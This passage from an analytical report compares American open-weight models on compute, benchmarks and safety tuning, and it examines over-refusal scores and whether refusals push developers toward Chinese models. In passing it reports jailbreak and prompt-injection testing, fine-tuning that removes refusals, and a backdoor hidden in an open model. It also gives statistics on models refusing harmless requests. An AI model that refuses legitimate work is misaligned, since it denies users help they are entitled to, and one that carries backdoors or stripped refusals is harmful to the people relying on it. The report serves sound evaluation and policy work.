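The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Beam therefore needs about 47 billion operations for each token it generates.

Only part of the saving comes from shorter answers. If GLM-5.2 is about the size of its successor, GLM-5.3, which has 40 billion active parameters, then Beam's fewer active parameters would cut the computing by a factor of 1.7, and its shorter answers by a further factor of about 2.

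Pogorelec points out that the formula leaves out the computing needed to read the prompt and run attention, as well as the overhead of serving the model. These omissions matter for agents, which often read long files and repeatedly reread the history of their work. Reflection itself calls the figure an approximate comparison of computing, not a measurement of cost.

### Where Beam trails

Beam is roughly level with GLM-5.2 but well behind the best Chinese models. On Terminal Bench 2.1, it scored 80.1, against 81.0 for GLM-5.2, 88.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 44.4, just above GLM-5.2's 44.0 but nearly 30 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam as approaching Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max on LongBench-v2, a test of working with long documents. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2,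 Reflection's main point of comparison, with GLM-5.3 in August.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the most awkward competitor for Reflection. It does much better than Beam on both tests, and it has only 16 billion active parameters, so by Reflection's formula each of its tokens takes about a third less computing than one of Beam's. Beam would have to finish a task with about a third fewer tokens to use as little computing. Reflection's chart of scores against tokens used doesn't show whether it does, because the chart leaves out DeepSeek, as Marshall noticed. It does include GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8 and several American models.

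Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares well with V4.1 Flash, and cited an early comment from Artificial Analysis that Beam looked like one of the most token-efficient open models "for its level of intelligence". That qualification matters because token efficiency doesn't save a company money if its task is too hard for Beam. FutureSearch reports that Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, well short of Antonoglou's hope for the most powerful one in the world.

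Still, Beam may suit companies that want a capable American model for routine work. Reflection also released lower-precision versions that need less memory. At one byte per parameter, Beam's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, less than a fifth of what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs.

### Other American releases

On October 15, a day before Reflection released Beam's weights, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, so each token takes about 1.8 times as much computing as one of Beam's. Like Beam, it trails the top Chinese models on Terminal Bench. Four hosting companies immediately offered it for $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million tokens written, but Meta didn't publish how many tokens it uses per task. Buyers had some information about Beam's token use but no price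 for it, so they couldn't work out which model was cheaper.

Beam's Apache 2.0 licence is simpler than the licence for Muse Spark Open. Meta requires products built on Muse Spark Open to display its name, and any company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model. Apache 2.0 has neither condition. Meta did use Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters released in August, according to Hugging Face (2026).

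Thinking Machines' first Inkling model is closer to Beam in ability. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Inkling scored 77.6 and Beam 80.9 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, now scores well above Beam on the Intelligence Index with fewer active parameters. Amazon also released an open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1.

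### Beam's safety training and testing

Reflection was still doing its final safety tests when it previewed Beam, and promised to publish the results later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* has a safety section of about 40 pages.

Reflection first filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining data. It then trained a separate safety model from the same starting checkpoint as its coding and agent model. The safety model was trained first with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Reflection then used reinforcement learning with long conversations, agent tasks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Finally, it combined the two models through distillation, much as Nvidia combined its specialist teachers for Ultra.

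On Reflection's own tests, the Iris Safety Evaluations, Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests or steered them somewhere safer, and it complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. It probably fails to comply with harmless requests much less often in ordinary use, since tests like these usually include harmless requests that look suspicious.

Reflection says Beam's 88.9% is the highest rate among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. If the two measures are the rates above, every other open model on the frontier must comply with more harmless requests than Beam. Reflection has apparently chosen to be more cautious than its open competitors, which will annoy some users.

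Reflection trained two versions of its safety model, one with 100 billion parameters and one with 501 billion, using the same safety training. The larger one wrongly refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests. This suggests that some over-refusal comes from a model's failure to understand a request rather than from its developer's caution. This is only one comparison, but if the pattern holds more widely, small models, which make up most downloads, will tend to refuse more harmless requests than large ones.

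Reflection also assessed Beam for four severe risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It rated all four "Limited" under its own Open Safety Framework. This rating means Beam doesn't materially help attackers more than defenders, or add materially to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

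Comparing Beam with existing models makes sense for a single release, because withholding it would achieve little if a criminal could download something equally useful. But the comparison is a poor safeguard over many releases. If each developer measures its model against the latest open models, the field can become steadily more dangerous without any one release looking like a large step. Released weights can't be recalled, so each release permanently loosens the standard for the next.

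Outside companies also tested Beam before its release. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. Irregular, another security company, evaluated the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Reflection's release also includes tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes Beam's safety guardrails, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). A company that adapts Beam for its own products can use these tools to check that it hasn't accidentally weakened the model's refusals, but they don't prevent anyone from removing the refusals deliberately.

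## How their safety tuning compares with gpt-oss and Gemma

Some users of open models believe that safety tuning is driving developers away from American ones. This is true only if American open models refuse more harmless requests than Chinese models do, and if developers leave because of those refusals.

In a post titled *Gemma 4 IT EXCESSIVE safety brainwashing*, a user on Google's developer forum complained that safety considerations appear in Gemma 4's visible reasoning even when a request has nothing to do with safety. The user wanted locally run models to have only the limits the law requires.

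AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* describes how a team investigating a cyberattack used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse some 17,000 attack events. The team ran the model on its own machines after other models refused to process the attackers' code. Over-refusal has therefore led at least one group of users to choose a Chinese model, though AvePoint presents the episode as a point in favour of open weights, not of Chinese models in particular.

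Other critics think open models refuse too little. Researchers at the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested gpt-oss, Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3 by posing as malicious users. They concluded that the models' guardrails fall short. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how AI models behave as agents.

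The same model might refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, yet help with a disguised harmful request. A fair comparison has to count both kinds of error.

### How OpenAI and Google tuned their models

OpenAI removed some harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics from gpt-oss's pretraining data. In post-training, it taught the model to refuse unsafe requests using deliberative alignment, a method Reflection later used for Beam.

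OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to give priority to the system message, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. This should let a company that builds on the model set its own limits, but gpt-oss followed this order less reliably than OpenAI's closed o4-mini. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b resisted users' attempts to override the system message in 78% of cases on one test, against 92% for o4-mini.

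gpt-oss-120b mostly matched or beat o4-mini on OpenAI's harder set of disallowed requests. Its share of safe answers ranged from 69% for advice on nonviolent wrongdoing to 97% for sexual content involving minors. But a model that refused everything would score 100%, so the test doesn't measure whether gpt-oss refuses too much.

OpenAI then tested how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the model. It rewarded copies of gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests and trained them further in biology and cybersecurity. None of the copies reached the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High" capability. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

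OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b's knowledge of dangerous biology with that of DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. No model was consistently ahead, so OpenAI concluded that its release was unlikely to add much to what people could already download. Reflection later made a similar argument for Beam, with the same weakness. Still, OpenAI published more of its testing than its Chinese competitors did. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

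Google has published less detail about Gemma 4. It filtered child sexual abuse material and some personal information out of the training data, then applied what the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls "train-time mitigations". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, reports large safety improvements over Gemma 3 in every category tested, "while keeping unjustified refusals low", but doesn't give a rate for those refusals. Google ran the tests without safety filters, which makes sense for a model that people will run on their own machines.

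Outsiders can inspect Olmo's safety data, but with gpt-oss and Gemma they have to judge the safety tuning by how the models behave.

OpenAI also offers a guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes tests in which the model received several written policies with each text and had to apply all of them correctly. A company can therefore change its rules by editing a policy, without retraining the guard model or the model it protects.

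### Two scores instead of one

FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, measures both errors. It has 500 dangerous prompts about national security and public safety, and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. A model gets a risk score for its answers to the dangerous prompts and an over-refusal score for the harmless ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

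The table combines the 2025 scores from *FORTRESS* (2025) with Scale's newer results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Country | Weights | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 78.05 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | Closed | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | US | Open | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| o1 | US | Closed | 21.69 | 5.2 |
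| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, after Scale's training | US | Open | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Closed | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Open | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | Open | – | – |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | US | Open | – | – |
| Beam 1.0 | US | Open | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Open | – | – |

DeepSeek R1 fits the first premise well, since it refused almost no harmless prompts, while Lightning refused about one in 12. But R1 is from early 2025 and has the worst risk score in the table, so it isn't an example of good judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like R1 than like the other American models.

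In general, the models with lower risk scores refused more harmless prompts. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which did better than the original Lightning on both measures. It was therefore possible to make Lightning safer without making it refuse more harmless prompts.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 2026) describes an attempt to make Lightning safer in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts first cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Preference tuning and synthetic reasoning examples then lowered the score to 15.3, but over-refusal rose from 8.0% at the start to 12.5%.

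On 500 harmless prompts, that means about 62 refusals instead of 40. Scale's first 5 points of risk reduction added no refusals, but the next 5.5 points added about 22, or four per point. Whether the further reduction was worth it depends on the user. A defence agency might accept the extra refusals, while a company whose staff often ask about chemical accidents probably wouldn't.

Letting the model reason before answering mattered more than either step. Without reasoning, Lightning's risk score was 56.4 before the training and 38.1 after it. With reasoning, it did better than 38.1 even before the training. Like Reflection's comparison of its two safety models, this suggests that good refusals depend partly on how well a model understands the request.

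Scale also trained a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. For each of the 260 test requests, Scale wrote a lawful version of the same task. After training, Bolt declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. Refusals rose slightly on a separate over-refusal test. The trade-off was much milder here, perhaps because each harmful request differed from its lawful version in one clear way.

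Scale built FORTRESS and also supplied the training data that improved Lightning's score on it, so it isn't a neutral judge of the results. Independent tests with other prompts would be better evidence that the gains carry over to ordinary use.

### The Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched a broader measure, the Safety Index, on December 1, 2026. It combines five evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). These include versions of FORTRESS and of OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal, as well as a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and child abuse. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as bias and ideology.

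The overall score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. That makes it a poor test of the over-refusal claim by itself. Suppose, with invented weights, that refusals count for two thirds:

score = (2 × refusal rate + compliance rate) ÷ 3

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 86.7, the same as a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one. A developer would find the two very different to use, so anyone testing the first premise should compare compliance rates separately from the overall score.

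Even those would cover only part of the problem, because the harmless requests concern the same subjects as the harmful ones. A model could do well on the harmless requests and still annoy people who want help with fiction or politics.

Artificial Analysis runs open models locally without safety classifiers but tests closed models through their developers' own services. This reasonably imitates what someone trying to misuse a model would do, but a closed model's score can reflect the filters around it as well as the model itself.

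Nvidia, Microsoft, Reflection and Scale are partners in the project. Besides FORTRESS, the index includes a version of Iris Safety, apparently the evaluation Reflection developed for Beam. So two partners supplied tests that will be used to score their own or other partners' models. The public method makes favouritism easier to spot, but a developer still has an advantage on a test it designed.

Beam's own results on Iris aren't comparable with the FORTRESS scores, but they suggest that Beam is more cautious than its open competitors, which gives some support to the first premise.

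### Chinese models also refuse

Two recent comparisons suggest that a model's developer matters more than whether it is American or Chinese in determining how often it refuses harmful requests.

Ubicloud commissioned its *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from the security company Superagent. On standard tests of harmful requests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 98.1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 98.0, almost the same as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 at 98.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 84.4. All three open models did far worse than Claude when the tests adapted to their weaknesses. Ubicloud sells cloud services and has a commercial interest in how companies deploy open models.

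Arena, the model comparison site, found an even wider range among Chinese models in December. It took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, an American model, complied in 3.6% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was next at 8.4%, much closer to Inkling than to MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, also Chinese, which complied in 44.2%.

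Neither comparison measured refusals of harmless requests, so Kimi might be better than Nemotron at telling harmful and harmless requests apart, or it might over-refuse just as often. On the available evidence, some American open models refuse more harmless requests than some Chinese ones, but a general difference between the two countries' models is unproven. The evidence is especially limited for gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Olmo, which have no comparable over-refusal scores in the table.

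### Do refusals drive developers away?

The second premise has even less direct support. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) attributes the growth of open-weight models to lower costs, data privacy and greater control. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, emphasises that a company can run an open model entirely within its own systems. Control could include control over what a model refuses, but neither explanation depends on it.

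These are also reasons to choose an open model over a closed one, and they apply to Nemotron as much as to Qwen, so they can't explain why a developer would choose Qwen over another open model. Licences don't explain it well either, since Gemma 4 and Beam both use Apache 2.0. Capability and cost are more plausible reasons, given how Beam compares with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

American companies have warned about losing ground because of government regulation, not because their models refuse too much. ComplexDiscovery quotes Nvidia's open letter, which warned that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

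The popularity of gpt-oss also counts against the second premise. OpenAI gave it extensive safety training, yet gpt-oss-120b became one of the most downloaded models of its size. Safety tuning evidently didn't stop people from trying it, though some may have given up on it later because of refusals, which download counts wouldn't show. A better test would be to release two versions of one model that differ only in safety tuning and see which one developers keep using.

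Developers can also change an open model's refusals. OpenAI found that rewarding a model for complying with unsafe requests can be highly effective at removing refusals. Less drastic changes can be cheap. Scale's training of Bolt, which added refusals, took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, and a company could use similar methods to reduce the refusals that get in its way. If a company already plans to fine-tune a model, the default refusals shouldn't matter much.

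Default refusals mostly affect people who use a model without modifying it, including ordinary developers and casual misusers. Many people use the largest open models through a hosting company and never work with the weights directly. Even those who could retrain a model need suitable examples and a way to check the result, whereas trying a competing model can take a few minutes.

Fine-tuning can also change more than a company intends. In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance on the risks of open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. According to Markovic (2026) in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, it warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing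 a model can weaken its protections without reducing its task performance. A company that tests only the new version's task performance could miss the change.

Downloading a copy that someone else has modified to refuse less is easier, but riskier. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and one rented GPU. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which can confirm that the file matches the one the developer published, before testing how the model behaves. A modified copy would fail that check, so a company that wants fewer refusals is safer training the original weights itself.
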